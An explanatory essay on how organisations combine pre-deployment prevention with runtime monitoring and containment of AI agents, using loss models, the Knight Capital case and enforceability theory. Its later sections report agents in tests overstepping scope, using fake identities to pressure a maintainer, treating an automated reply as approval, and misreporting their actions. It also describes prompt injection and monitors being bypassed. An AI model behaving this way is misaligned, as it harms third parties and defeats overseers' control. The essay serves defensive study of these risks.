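# Runtime monitoring and pre-deployment prevention for autonomous AI agents: what visibility and containment require

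## What prevention, monitoring and containment mean for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, which are programs that read or change other systems. An agent's mistake can delete a record or pay an invoice before anyone notices it, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until a person acts on it.

Organisations guard against this in two ways that people often see as competing. Pre-deployment prevention covers everything they decide before the agent starts: its training, testing, isolation from other systems and permissions. Runtime monitoring means observing the agent while it works. A common security argument for combining them is that prevention can never be complete, so organisations must observe their agents continuously, and that stopping a misbehaving agent fast enough can make up for what prevention missed. The last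 claim is the most open to doubt, because it depends on how quickly harm builds up and whether anyone can undo it.

### One task, step by step

Suppose a company has an agent answer its customer mail. When a customer asks for a list of her past orders, the agent reads the email, queries the customer database, writes the results to a file and sends it to her. This is an ordinary use of an agent. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* lists agents with access to email, customer records and finance systems among the deployments that leave companies more exposed.

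The model by itself only produces text. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, carries out its requests, known as tool calls, and keeps the log. This task needs at least four tool calls, and the harness returns the result of each to the model before the model makes the next one.

An attacker can try to get at the company's data through email, because anyone can write to the company and the agent reads their messages in the same stream of input as the company's own instructions. The attacker might add a line telling the agent to export the whole customer table, which security researchers call prompt injection.

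To query the database, an agent needs an account with the right password or token. If it borrows a clerk's login, the database log shows the clerk's name, and nobody can later separate her queries from the agent's. An agent identity avoids this because it is a credential that belongs to one agent, or one running instance of it, and ties its actions to a responsible person.

Nothing outside the company is affected until the message is sent. Before then, the company could delete the file without any outsider having seen it, but sending the message puts a copy on a machine the company does not control.

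An agent's blast radius is everything it could damage with the access it holds, which can be far larger than its task. If an agent only needs to read one customer's orders, but its account can read every customer's and delete rows, the blast radius is the whole table. The remedy is "least privilege", one of eight design principles for secure systems set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975). Under this principle, every program should run with the smallest set of privileges its job requires, which limits the damage from an accident or error.

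Suppose a prompt injection succeeds at 10:00 and the agent starts emailing out one customer record per second. An alert goes off at 10:04, and an engineer revokes the agent's mail credential at 10:10. The detection delay, which runs from the first harmful action to the alert that leads to a response, is four minutes. The containment time, which runs from that alert until the agent can do no further harm, is six minutes. By then, 600 records have left the company. If the agent had sent the whole customer table in one message at 10:00, a faster response to the alert would not have kept any of the records from leaving.

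The engineer's action was an example of containment, which means stopping an agent from doing further harm by halting it, revoking its credentials or cutting its connections. OpenAI's 2023 white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* distinguishes withdrawing one kind of access (to financial credentials, say) from shutting the agent down altogether. Either can leave a task half-finished. In the paper's example, someone switches off an agent that has sent two of five meeting invitations. The paper suggests that agents prepare a fallback in advance, such as a script that tells the two invitees what happened. An agent may also have started other agents to do parts of its work, and whoever stops the first one has to find and stop those too.

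### Prevention that works at run time

Some runtime controls are also preventive. "Runtime" refers to when a control operates, and "prevention" refers to what it achieves.

The clearest case is a gate, a check that allows, holds or blocks an action before it takes effect. When the agent asks to send the file, the harness can compare the recipient's address with the one in the customer's record and hold the message if they differ. This check happens at run time, but before any data has left. A monitor observes actions and raises an alert during or after them, without itself blocking anything. It could make the same comparison on the mail log a minute later and find the same mismatch, but the file would already have been sent.

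We can sort the common controls by when someone sets the rule and whether the control acts before or after the effect. A sandbox here is an isolated environment that keeps the agent's actions from affecting anything outside it, and rollback means restoring a system to an earlier state.

| Control | When does someone fix the rule? | Before or after the effect? | In the email task |
|---|---|---|---|
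| Training | Before the agent starts | Before | The model learns to ignore orders inside a customer's email |
| Pre-release tests | Before the agent starts | Before | Testers send hostile emails and fix what fails |
| Sandbox | Before the agent starts | Before | The agent works on a machine with no route to payroll |
| Permissions | Before the agent starts; an operator can withdraw them later | Before | The account can read orders but cannot delete them |
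| Gate | Usually before the agent starts; the decision falls at each action | Before | The harness holds a message to an unknown address |
| Monitor | Before the agent starts, or while it runs | During or after | An alert follows a burst of database queries |
| Rollback | The operator prepares it beforehand and triggers it when needed | After | The operator restores an overwritten record; a sent email stays sent |

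Gates are an old idea. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, "complete mediation", requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. They pointed out that the system then needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. This matters for agents because a gate that cannot distinguish the agent's requests from the clerk's cannot apply different rules to them.

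However, a gate works only as well as its rule. A rule that is too strict produces false positives, which are alerts or blocks triggered by harmless actions. For example, the gate might block a reply to the customer because she wrote from a new address. Requiring a person's approval doesn't fully solve the problem, because someone who has to approve many actions must decide on each one quickly, and OpenAI raises the concern that they may end up approving actions without properly reviewing them. Agents can also get around a rule by acting through people. The white paper describes an agent that is barred from taking an action but allowed to send email, so it persuades a person to take the action instead. An agent whose whole job is correspondence would have many opportunities to do this.

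Sandboxes can also have gaps that let an agent reach the outside. In IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*, the Gartner analyst Meghan Hollis says companies can build a sandbox from familiar parts such as firewall rules and network segmentation. She advises them to check it for open ports or backdoors.

Sources differ on where prevention ends and monitoring begins. In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that safety for agents belongs in the harness more than in the model's training, and they list monitors as preventive mechanisms alongside sandboxes and permission gates. That classification is fair for a monitor that can stop an action before it happens, though such a monitor is effectively a gate. Some products also combine prevention and containment. Sysdig, a security company, says its product checks each agent action against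 company policy, blocks violations before they run and kills the process if one gets past (Help Net Security, *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*, 2026). The blocking is a gate, and killing the process is containment for violations the gate misses.

Operators choosing between a gate and a monitor can use a sensible rule of thumb from OpenAI: actions that people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval. In the email task, a monitor is enough for writing the file, since anyone can delete it, but sending it should have a gate.

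### What there is to observe

Observing an agent involves tracking four things. Data access is what the agent read, from the text of the email to every customer row the query returned. Identity use is which credential each request carried and which person is responsible for it. Actions are the agent's tool calls, with their targets and results. Deviations are departures from a baseline, which is a record of the agent's normal behaviour. For example, an agent that usually opens one customer's record per email might open four hundred.

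Knowing an agent's permissions does not show what it did. In *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI*, Goli (2026) grants that security teams can say what an agent may do, but asks whether they can prove what it did. The company cannot rely on the agent's own summary either. Paul Cragg of the security firm NormCyber told ITPro that an agent will sometimes delete data or bypass a control and then report that the task went fine. The record therefore has to come from the harness and the systems the agent touches. Even a harness log may lack detail. Sysdig, which sells more detailed records, puts the ratio at about seven operating-system processes for each action in an agent's log.

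Agents are in one respect easier to observe than employees, because developers can design them to produce detailed records of everything they do. *Governing AI Agents*, a legal study, makes this point but cautions that agents' speed and scale defeat traditional monitoring (*Governing AI Agents*, 2025). The usual answer is to have a second AI model review the first. OpenAI estimates that using the same model to review all the agent's text could double the computing cost or increase it further. A hostile email can also hijack the reviewing model if that model reads it to judge the agent's reply, and then no alert goes off.

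### The assumption that some intrusions succeed

The case for monitoring for what prevention misses is much older than language models. Saltzer and Schroeder explained that prevention is hard to complete because its goal is negative. To show that a system stops all unauthorised use, one must show that its designers anticipated every possible threat. Practice in the 1970s supported their argument, since penetration exercises on a large number of general-purpose systems had all succeeded.

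They also considered the alternative, which they called "compromise recording". Their example was a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can easily get at the papers, but only by breaking the cabinet, so the next person to open it will know. That is enough for some secrets, because an army that learns its battle plan was stolen can draw up another. They had doubts about using the method in computers, where a break-in usually leaves no physical damage and a clever attacker can erase the record of it. The same objection applies to an agent that has permission to write to its own log.

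In 2010 Debora Plunkett of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence and code-making agency, told a conference that the NSA had to build its systems "on the assumption that adversaries will get in", as Fox News reported. Rash (2010), in *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step*, remarked that this idea was hardly new to people in the field. Microsoft built a routine on the same assumption, which Microsoft's *Red Teaming* (2014) called "Assume Breach". A red team of the company's own specialists attacks its cloud services to test detection and response. According to iTnews' *At Microsoft, red and blue hacker teams battle to control infrastructure*, the defending blue team does not know whether an intruder is a colleague or a real attacker, and it aims to cut the average time to detection and recovery. Detection delay and containment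 time are closely related to those two measures.

The current form of the doctrine is "zero trust". In *Zero Trust Architecture*, guidance from the American standards institute NIST, Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) tell organisations to assume that an attacker is already inside and to check each access request on its merits, wherever on the network it comes from. NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guidelines* add constant monitoring and automatic containment of the damage.

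An agent fits this picture a little awkwardly, because the company installed it and gave it valid credentials. But Saltzer and Schroeder had already named the intruder who is otherwise a legitimate user of the system as their biggest complication. An agent following instructions in a hostile email is such an intruder. So are agents that overstep their limits with no attacker involved, as OpenAI's did when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

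### From intruders to agents

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is arguably the first systematic treatment of how to observe agents in use. OpenAI had already recommended a ledger of the agent's actions, automatic monitoring and unique identifiers, among other practices. Chan and colleagues focused on observation itself and worked through who could see what, and with what drawbacks.

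They use "visibility" to mean information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. They think tests before release cannot supply this information because users and deployers (a deployer operates the system and serves it to users) later retrain the model, attach tools to it and wrap it in software that makes it more autonomous. The developer of the model in the email task may have tested it carefully without ever seeing the customer database.

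"Visibility into AI Agents" proposes three measures. Agent identifiers mark an agent's outputs, including its requests to other systems, and can carry details such as the agent's permissions and the people responsible for it. Real-time monitoring analyses activity as it happens, so the deployer can step in. Activity logs keep selected inputs and outputs for later investigation.

Chan and colleagues distinguish monitoring from logging. A deployer can monitor an agent without keeping a log, just as a messaging app can delete an abusive message immediately without storing the conversation. Such monitoring catches only what someone can recognise at that moment, which suits clear rules like spending caps or limits on tools. Other harms show up only over months. If a hiring agent favours one group of applicants, each decision may look acceptable on its own, so investigators will want the logs.

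Identifiers, monitors and logs tend to be more intrusive the more informative they are. A log that records only "queried one customer, sent one file" exposes little private data but does little to explain an incident. A log with the full text of every query result would let an investigator reconstruct the incident, but it would also be a second copy of the customer database that someone could steal. Chan and colleagues propose matching the amount of data collected to the risk of the activity and restricting who may see identifiable records. They do not call for immediate adoption, and ask for more work on feasibility and on the harm to privacy.

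The scheme relies on the deployer, who by default sees everything that goes into and comes out of the agent, whereas the provider of a single tool sees only the requests that reach it. People who download a model and run it on their own hardware bypass that central observer. If the company in the example did so, nobody else could watch the whole task, and the company would have to attach the identifiers, run the monitor and keep the logs itself.

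## Theory: when fast containment can make up for imperfect prevention

The argument for relying on fast containment is that prevention sometimes fails, and agents work so quickly that one that has gone wrong can do a lot of damage before anyone happens to notice. On this view, organisations must monitor their agents and be able to stop them within minutes.

Ng and colleagues argue that prevention is imperfect, at least where it depends on training. Training uses a limited set of examples to reward a model for scoring well on a statistical proxy for what people want, and a deployed agent will meet requests unlike any of those examples. They want the harness to block dangerous actions rather than mainly send alerts, and to accept a task as finished only when the log contains agreed proof, such as a test run.

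Security teams use automated detection and scripted responses, but people still decide which alerts are real and what to do about them. According to *BlueSTAR* (2026), a design for automated cyber defence, this arrangement was sound while attacks moved at human speed. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face took thousands of separate actions at machine speed.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends quarantining any agent that departs from its baseline. During quarantine, the harness pauses the agent's tools or lets it only simulate actions, and an operator revokes its short-lived credentials. The survey claims that this kind of monitoring and response shortens the time to containment and reduces the blast radius.

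Critics reply that an alert after an irreversible act only records it. In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the software company Coralogix, describes an agent in a cybersecurity test that had internet access because of a configuration error. The agent entered three real systems before it recognised the mistake and stopped. Assaraf wants a check between the agent and each action, with human approval for the irreversible ones. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of the research on defences, likewise finds that detection and audit mainly help people respond to an attack and reconstruct it. But it only partly supports the critics, because the strongest evidence for isolation and separated privileges comes from bounded settings.

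If an agent can act fast enough to do all its damage in one second, that is a reason to monitor it closely, but also a reason to expect that monitoring won't help. Whether monitoring helps depends on how harm builds up over time.

### How small failure rates add up

Suppose, for illustration, that at each step an agent has a 0.1% chance of doing something harmful that prevention fails to stop. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one such failure in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Cutting the failure rate to 0.01% lowers that chance to about 10%, but it returns to about 63% over 10,000 steps. So even a low failure rate per step can make at least one failure likely when an agent runs all day.

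Independence means that a failure at one step doesn't change the chance of a failure at the next. Agents' failures often aren't independent. An agent that has read a hostile email carries the text into its later steps, and an agent that has misunderstood its task will probably keep misunderstanding it. In *CENTRY*, a mathematical framework for monitoring AI risk, Banerjee and Raju (2026) also caution that successive AI interactions are often dependent.

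The chance of at least one failure in a 1,000-step run can differ greatly from 63% if steps do not fail independently. If steps fail or succeed together in blocks of ten, there are only 100 independent chances to fail, and the figure drops to about 10%. If one cause decides the whole run, it drops to 0.1%, but in that one run in a thousand every step fails. If failures are spread so evenly that no run has more than one, every run has exactly one and the figure is 100%. All these cases average one failure per 1,000 steps and differ only in how the failures are clustered.

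Containment helps more when failures cluster, because an operator who stops the agent after the first one prevents the rest. If failures are independent, the harmful action is already over by the time of the alert and the next is on average a thousand steps away, so stopping the agent helps only if the first action set off continuing damage.

Prevention and monitoring can also fail on the same attacks. A hostile email that gets past an agent's training may well get past a reviewing model with similar training. A monitor's detection rate on ordinary test attacks can therefore overstate its detection rate on attacks that prevention has missed.

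### A model of the loss

A simple formula makes the trade-off between prevention and containment explicit:

Loss = N(1 − q) × [F + r(dT + (1 − d)M)]

Suppose there are N harmful attempts, whether by an attacker or through the agent's own error, and prevention stops a share q of them, so N(1 − q) get through. Each attempt that gets through does immediate harm F, then further harm at a rate of r per minute. The monitor detects a share d of these incidents. A detected incident lasts T minutes, which is the detection delay plus the containment time, and an undetected one lasts M minutes.

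This example assumes 1,000 attempts, harm of $500 per minute, and undetected incidents that last 600 minutes. These numbers, like all the dollar figures in the table, are invented.

| Share prevented (q) | Share of the rest detected (d) | Immediate harm (F) | Average duration | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | $1,000 | 600 minutes | $3.01 million |
| 95% | All, contained in 5 minutes | $1,000 | 5 minutes | $175,000 |
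| 95% | 80%, contained in 5 minutes | $1,000 | 124 minutes | $3.15 million |
| 99% | None | $200,000 | 600 minutes | $5.0 million |
| 95% | All, contained in 5 minutes | $200,000 | 5 minutes | $10.1 million |

When immediate harm is small and detection is perfect, containment more than makes up for weaker prevention. Five times as many attempts get through, but the total loss is about one-seventeenth as large. An organisation with both 99% prevention and perfect five-minute containment would lose even less, $35,000.

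The advantage disappears when the monitor misses one incident in five. Preventing 95% of attempts lets 50 through, and a monitor that detects 80% of those leaves ten running unseen, as many as with 99% prevention and no monitor. Those ten cost $3.01 million, and the 40 detected incidents add another $140,000. Faster containment would barely help, because cutting T from five minutes to zero would save only $100,000 of the $3.15 million total.

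When each incident causes $200,000 of immediate harm, better prevention leads to lower losses than even a perfect monitor. Containment can reduce only the part of the loss that grows with time, so the 50 incidents cost at least $10 million however quickly someone stops them.

### Conditions for substitution

The break-even points follow from the formula. Call the average duration of an incident t, so that t = dT + (1 − d)M, and suppose the weaker prevention lets through k times as many attempts as the stronger. Weaker prevention with a monitor then costs less than stronger prevention without one if

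k(F + rt) < F + rM.

In the example, k is 5. With immediate harm of $1,000 and containment in five minutes, the monitor has to detect about 81% of incidents to break even, so 80% is slightly too low. With perfect detection, the operator could take almost two hours to contain each incident and still do better than break even. With perfect detection and five-minute containment, the immediate harm has to stay below about $72,000.

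So fast containment can replace some prevention when most of the harm builds up gradually, the monitor catches nearly all of what gets past prevention, and stopping the agent ends the harm. The last condition is easy to overlook. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, examine a fictional robotics company that uses an AI agent to write product code. One of their challenges to the claim that the company could take the agent down in time concerns code already in shipped products. Switching off the agent would not change the code in robots that customers have already bought.

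The formula also assumes that harm grows at a constant rate, which is often not the case. Harm can level off once nothing is left to damage. In the earlier email example, the agent sent out one record per second and the alert came after four minutes. If the table had held only 240 records, all of them would have been sent by then, and the six minutes that containment took would have added no harm. Harm can also accelerate, for instance if an agent starts further agents or finds a credential that opens more systems. Damage is then fastest in the last minutes of an incident, so shortening the incident even slightly can prevent a lot of harm, and a single undetected incident can account for most of the total harm.

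An organisation can often change F. A gate that limits each payment to $1,000, or a mail server that holds outgoing messages for ten minutes, turns immediate harm into harm that someone can still interrupt. Containment depends on these preventive measures. Holding irreversible actions for approval, as Assaraf recommends, has a similar effect, because the harm left to the monitor is then mostly harm that an operator can still limit. He warns against requiring approval for every action in a production system, because an agent that needs permission for each routine check is nearly useless during an incident.

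### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes and ultimately lost more than $460 million. The software was an automated order router, not an AI agent, but it acted on live systems with valid access, and nobody checked its orders before they took effect. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the American markets regulator. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying most of the findings.

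Knight had been installing new code on eight servers, and a technician missed one. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on the servers. Power Peg was meant to stop sending orders once a customer's order was filled, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted filled shares and had not retested the rest. When flagged orders reached the eighth server, it kept sending orders to the market regardless of how many shares Knight had already bought or sold. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

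The loss averaged about $10 million per minute over 45 minutes, or roughly $115 per trade. It surely didn't grow at a steady rate, because it depended on what the unwanted positions turned out to be worth. Still, this is close to the case where containment should help most, because each action did little harm but letting them continue did a great deal. At the average rate, stopping the router after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $50 million.

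Knight's staff had signs of trouble before the market opened. An internal system sent 97 emails naming a Power Peg error between about 8:01 that morning and the opening at 9:30. Nobody had designed those emails as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and no one acted on them in time. At the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. Knight's main risk monitor relied entirely on people watching it. It did not show the limits, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy.

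So the detection delay, counted from the first bad trades, was probably short, and containment took up most of the 45 minutes. Knight had no procedures for when staff should disconnect a malfunctioning system. The technology team tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made things worse because those servers then began running Power Peg too.

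The SEC faulted Knight for lacking clear guidance on disconnection, which is a failure of containment. But it also found that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event, and that Knight should have had automatic controls to block orders beyond a set amount of capital. Both measures would have cost far less than losing $10 million per minute. For agents, the case is a good reason to decide in advance who may disconnect a system without waiting for a diagnosis, because every minute spent on diagnosis counts towards T.

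### Rare harm and false alarms

Even a monitor that detects nearly all harmful actions is hard to use when those actions are rare. Suppose an organisation's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. Its monitor detects 99% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. These numbers are again invented, but both rates would be respectable for a detector. The monitor will raise about ten true alerts and 10,000 false ones a day, so about one alert in a thousand is real.

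This is the base-rate problem. Detecting all ten harmful actions would hardly change the ratio, because almost all the alerts come from the 999,990 harmless actions. For half the alerts to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, a thousand times lower.

If an analyst needs five minutes for each alert, reviewing 10,000 alerts a day takes more than 800 hours, or about 100 people working eight-hour shifts. A team that could review only 1,000 a day, chosen at random, would see one true alert. The monitor would still detect 99% of the harmful actions, but only about 10% would lead to a response, so d in the loss formula would be about 10%, not 99%. With 95% prevention, $1,000 of immediate harm and five-minute containment of the alerts that someone reads, the loss would rise to about $13.6 million.

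The organisation could add a second check that reviews only the alerts. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would leave about ten true alerts and 100 false ones, which a small team could handle. But two checks often make the same mistakes. For example, both may flag a legitimate database query because it is unusual.

Another response is to contain every suspect automatically, without waiting for a reviewer. At these rates, the organisation would interrupt harmless work about 10,000 times a day. A stricter threshold reduces those interruptions but misses more attacks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a simulation in which automatic containment cut the median time to containment from 28.7 minutes to 8.9, but contained 17 attacks, compared with 32 under human review. By the loss formula, that could easily increase losses,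 because an uncontained attack may run for hours.

Monitors can avoid many false alerts by judging larger units than single actions. If the same million actions make up 10,000 tasks, a 1% false positive rate per task gives about 100 false alerts a day. Detection is slower, though, because the monitor has to see enough of a task to judge it, and some of the harm will have happened by then.

### What a monitor can enforce

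Even with no false alarms, no monitor can enforce certain rules by watching an agent and stopping it. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out which rules these are. It studies execution monitoring, in which a mechanism follows a program step by step and terminates it when it is about to break a rule. Because this mechanism acts before the forbidden step, it is a gate in the sense used above, so its limits apply even more strongly to a monitor that only raises alerts.

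Such a mechanism sees one run of the program, and only the part that has already happened. Schneider derived three requirements from this. Write p for the test that the mechanism applies to a run:

- A set of runs obeys the rule only if every run in it passes p by itself, without comparison to the others.
- If p rejects the beginning of a run, it must reject every possible continuation. The program might stop at any moment, so the mechanism cannot let a violation pass in the hope that a later step will put it right.
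- If p rejects a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet all three are called safety properties. Informally, they require that some specified bad thing never happens. Schneider proved that every rule that execution monitoring can enforce is a safety property.

His simplest example forbids a program from sending a message after it has read a file. The mechanism only has to track whether the program has read a file and, once it has, block sending but nothing else. This rule would be useless for the customer-mail agent, whose job is to read order records and send them. A more practical rule would let the agent, after reading a customer's record, write only to that customer's address. This is also a safety property, so a gate could enforce it.

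Information flow is different because, as Schneider explains, whether information flows from one value to another depends in part on what happens in other possible runs, so no test of a single run can settle it. Suppose a customer emails the agent and hides an instruction to begin the reply with "Hello" if a certain other customer owes money, and with "Dear" if he does not. The agent looks up his account and replies "Hello". Nothing in the reply is confidential, and it goes to the right address. It is a leak only because the agent would have written "Dear" if the other customer had owed nothing, and that run never took place.

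A gate can still prevent the leak by enforcing a stricter rule, for example that the agent may open only the sender's own record. Schneider notes that mechanisms said to stop information flow work this way, by enforcing a rule that implies no such flow occurs. But a stricter rule may also forbid harmless runs, such as one in which a customer asks about an order her husband placed. A rule that forbids every run can be enforced perfectly, but the organisation could then not use the agent at all.

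Because of this limit, prevention can do something that runtime observation can't. Compilers and theorem-provers examine a program before it runs and can draw conclusions about all its possible runs. Schneider therefore excludes them from execution monitoring and leaves open how much more they can enforce. Nobody can yet prove such conclusions about everything a language model might do, but testers can run the same task twice, changing only one customer's secret, and compare the replies. A difference would reveal the leak in the example, though finding none in a few tests wouldn't prove that the agent never leaks.

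The converse of Schneider's result does not hold, since some safety properties are also impossible to enforce. One example is the rule that no user may be denied a resource for more than a set number of seconds. A mechanism can stop a program, but the deadline will still pass. A promise that no harm will last longer than five minutes has the same form. If an agent has already installed a program on another machine, halting the agent does not stop that program, and the five minutes can still run out. The organisation therefore has to build and test its ability to contain harm quickly, because a rule in the harness cannot guarantee it.

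Even for enforceable rules, the mechanism must be able to stop the program, and the program must not be able to alter the mechanism or its records. The rule must also cover every route to the forbidden action. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them deep inside it. Covering every route is hard when an agent can run arbitrary commands, because it could send data through an email program, a web request or a shared folder.

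*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, refined the theory by separating actions that a mechanism can control from those it can only observe. A gate in the harness controls the agent's tool calls, but it can at most observe what a recipient does with an email after it arrives. A monitor that only raises alerts can only observe actions, so its effect depends on someone else responding in time.

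### A theorem about time to containment

In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju try to predict how long that response will take. Their system maintains separate risk estimates for an AI system's data, hardware and models. When an estimate exceeds its limit, their system intervenes, for example by disabling an unreliable data source. Their theorem concerns the expected time from the start of a period of excess risk until the estimates are back within a set tolerance. This time corresponds to T in the loss formula.

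They measure the excess, V, by taking the amount by which each estimate exceeds its limit, squaring it and adding up the results. The theorem then states:

Expected time to containment ≤ Δ/c + E[V]/(αη − ε)

Δ/c bounds the expected detection delay. E[V] is the expected excess at the moment of detection, and η is the tolerance below which the excess counts as contained. On average, intervention in each monitoring cycle removes at least a fraction α of the excess, while new risk adds at most ε. As long as the excess is above η, it therefore falls by at least αη − ε per cycle on average, and dividing the starting excess by that rate bounds the expected number of cycles from detection to containment.

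Small changes in the denominator can change the bound greatly. Banerjee and Raju describe a medical assistant whose data has a risk estimate of 0.977 against a limit of 0.3, so the squared excess is about 0.46. With invented values of 0.5 for α, 0.04 for η and 0.01 for ε, the bound on the time after detection is about 46 cycles. If ε rises to 0.019, the bound becomes about 460 cycles. At 0.02, the theorem gives no bound, because new risk may arrive as fast as intervention removes it.

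The theorem assumes that the expected detection delay is finite, that intervention is effective from the moment of detection, and that αη is greater than ε. Banerjee and Raju call these strong assumptions that operators must demonstrate for each application. The assumption about intervention can fail in practice. When Knight's staff intervened by removing the working code from seven servers, they increased the rate of harm.

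A separate theorem derives a finite detection delay, but it assumes that the monitoring system knows the new pattern of risk, and uses it correctly, from the moment the change begins. A monitor lacks that knowledge when an attack is novel, so the theorem doesn't support a finite delay in that case.

The framework also shows why reducing false alarms can slow detection. If the estimates follow a bell curve around their normal level, Banerjee and Raju's bound on the false alarm rate falls very quickly as the alarm threshold rises. A threshold about 2.8 standard deviations above normal is enough for a rate of 1%, and about 4.7 is enough for the 0.001% needed in the base-rate example. But a higher threshold takes longer to reach, and their bound on detection delay grows without limit as the threshold approaches the point where the theorem no longer applies. A mild but persistent problem might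 then never set off the alarm.

Two systems with equal containment times can expose people to very different amounts of harm, so a further result bounds the total excess risk over the containment period. This bound is the framework's closest equivalent to the part of the loss formula that grows with time. The framework has no counterpart to F, the immediate harm. After an agent has sent out a customer table, the risk estimates can return to normal within minutes, and the theorem would count the incident as contained even though the leak cannot be undone. Banerjee and Raju have not yet tested the framework experimentally on large AI systems, so operators would still have to measure the quantities the theorem identifies.

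## Experiments on prevention: training, testing and access limits

An organisation needs to know what share of harmful actions each preventive measure stops, which is used to calculate q in the loss formula, and how many legitimate tasks the agent can no longer complete because of it. The share stopped is of little use on its own, because a company could stop every prompt injection by switching off its mail agent.

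### Whether trained agents stay in scope

Training and instructions work only if the agent obeys, though they seem easy to adopt because they leave the agent's access unchanged. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured how often agents disobey.

In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time in its cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Cheating meant taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to reach the goal. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted it in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The models often did not admit it when questioned afterwards.

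A week later, AISI discovered that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people. The test compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent tries to break into, using 122 runs across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

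Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 left the scope in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), Sol in 1 of 35 (about 3%), and the other five models in none of their 44. These rates are unreliable because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages telling others how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the actions to one agent's sustained activity.

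The conditions were also unusually permissive. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous cyber activity, and the public cannot use the models without them. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but it did not tell the agents how they were allowed to use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it had to leave the scope to solve the task. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

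AISI's next test gives partial evidence on whether clearer instructions might have prevented some of this. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Language models simulated the whole environment, including the internet, so no action reached a real system. The cyber classifiers were again off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software suppliers in 29.2% of its runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

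Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. For requests like these to prevent an action, the harness would have to hold the action until someone with the authority to approve it did so.

According to AISI, the main limitation of the test is that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation. This could have made it more careful or more reckless than it would be in real use. AISI still thinks the model might attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

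OpenAI got nearly the opposite result from its own test, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI based this test on the Hugging Face break-in. Training may have fixed the kind of overreach OpenAI already knew about and left other kinds in place, but the two tests differ in too many ways to settle this.

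A score of 0% also doesn't prove that an agent never fails. If an agent fails on 1% of tasks and failures are independent, it has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of completing 300 test runs without a failure. So 300 runs without a failure cannot confidently rule out a failure rate just under 1%. At that rate, an organisation running 10,000 similar tasks a day would see almost 100 failures a day.

An organisation cannot assume that each new model will behave better than the last. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks.

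### What pre-release testing caught and what it misses

Testing can stop a badly behaved model from reaching users. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan in September because of its own test results. The model sometimes continued tasks without asking the user for permission, used external tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

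The decision also shows that training an agent to stay in scope may make it complete fewer tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. But the persistence that helps an agent work around a broken web page may also lead it to bypass a restriction. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said that it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permissions while still letting it push through obstacles.

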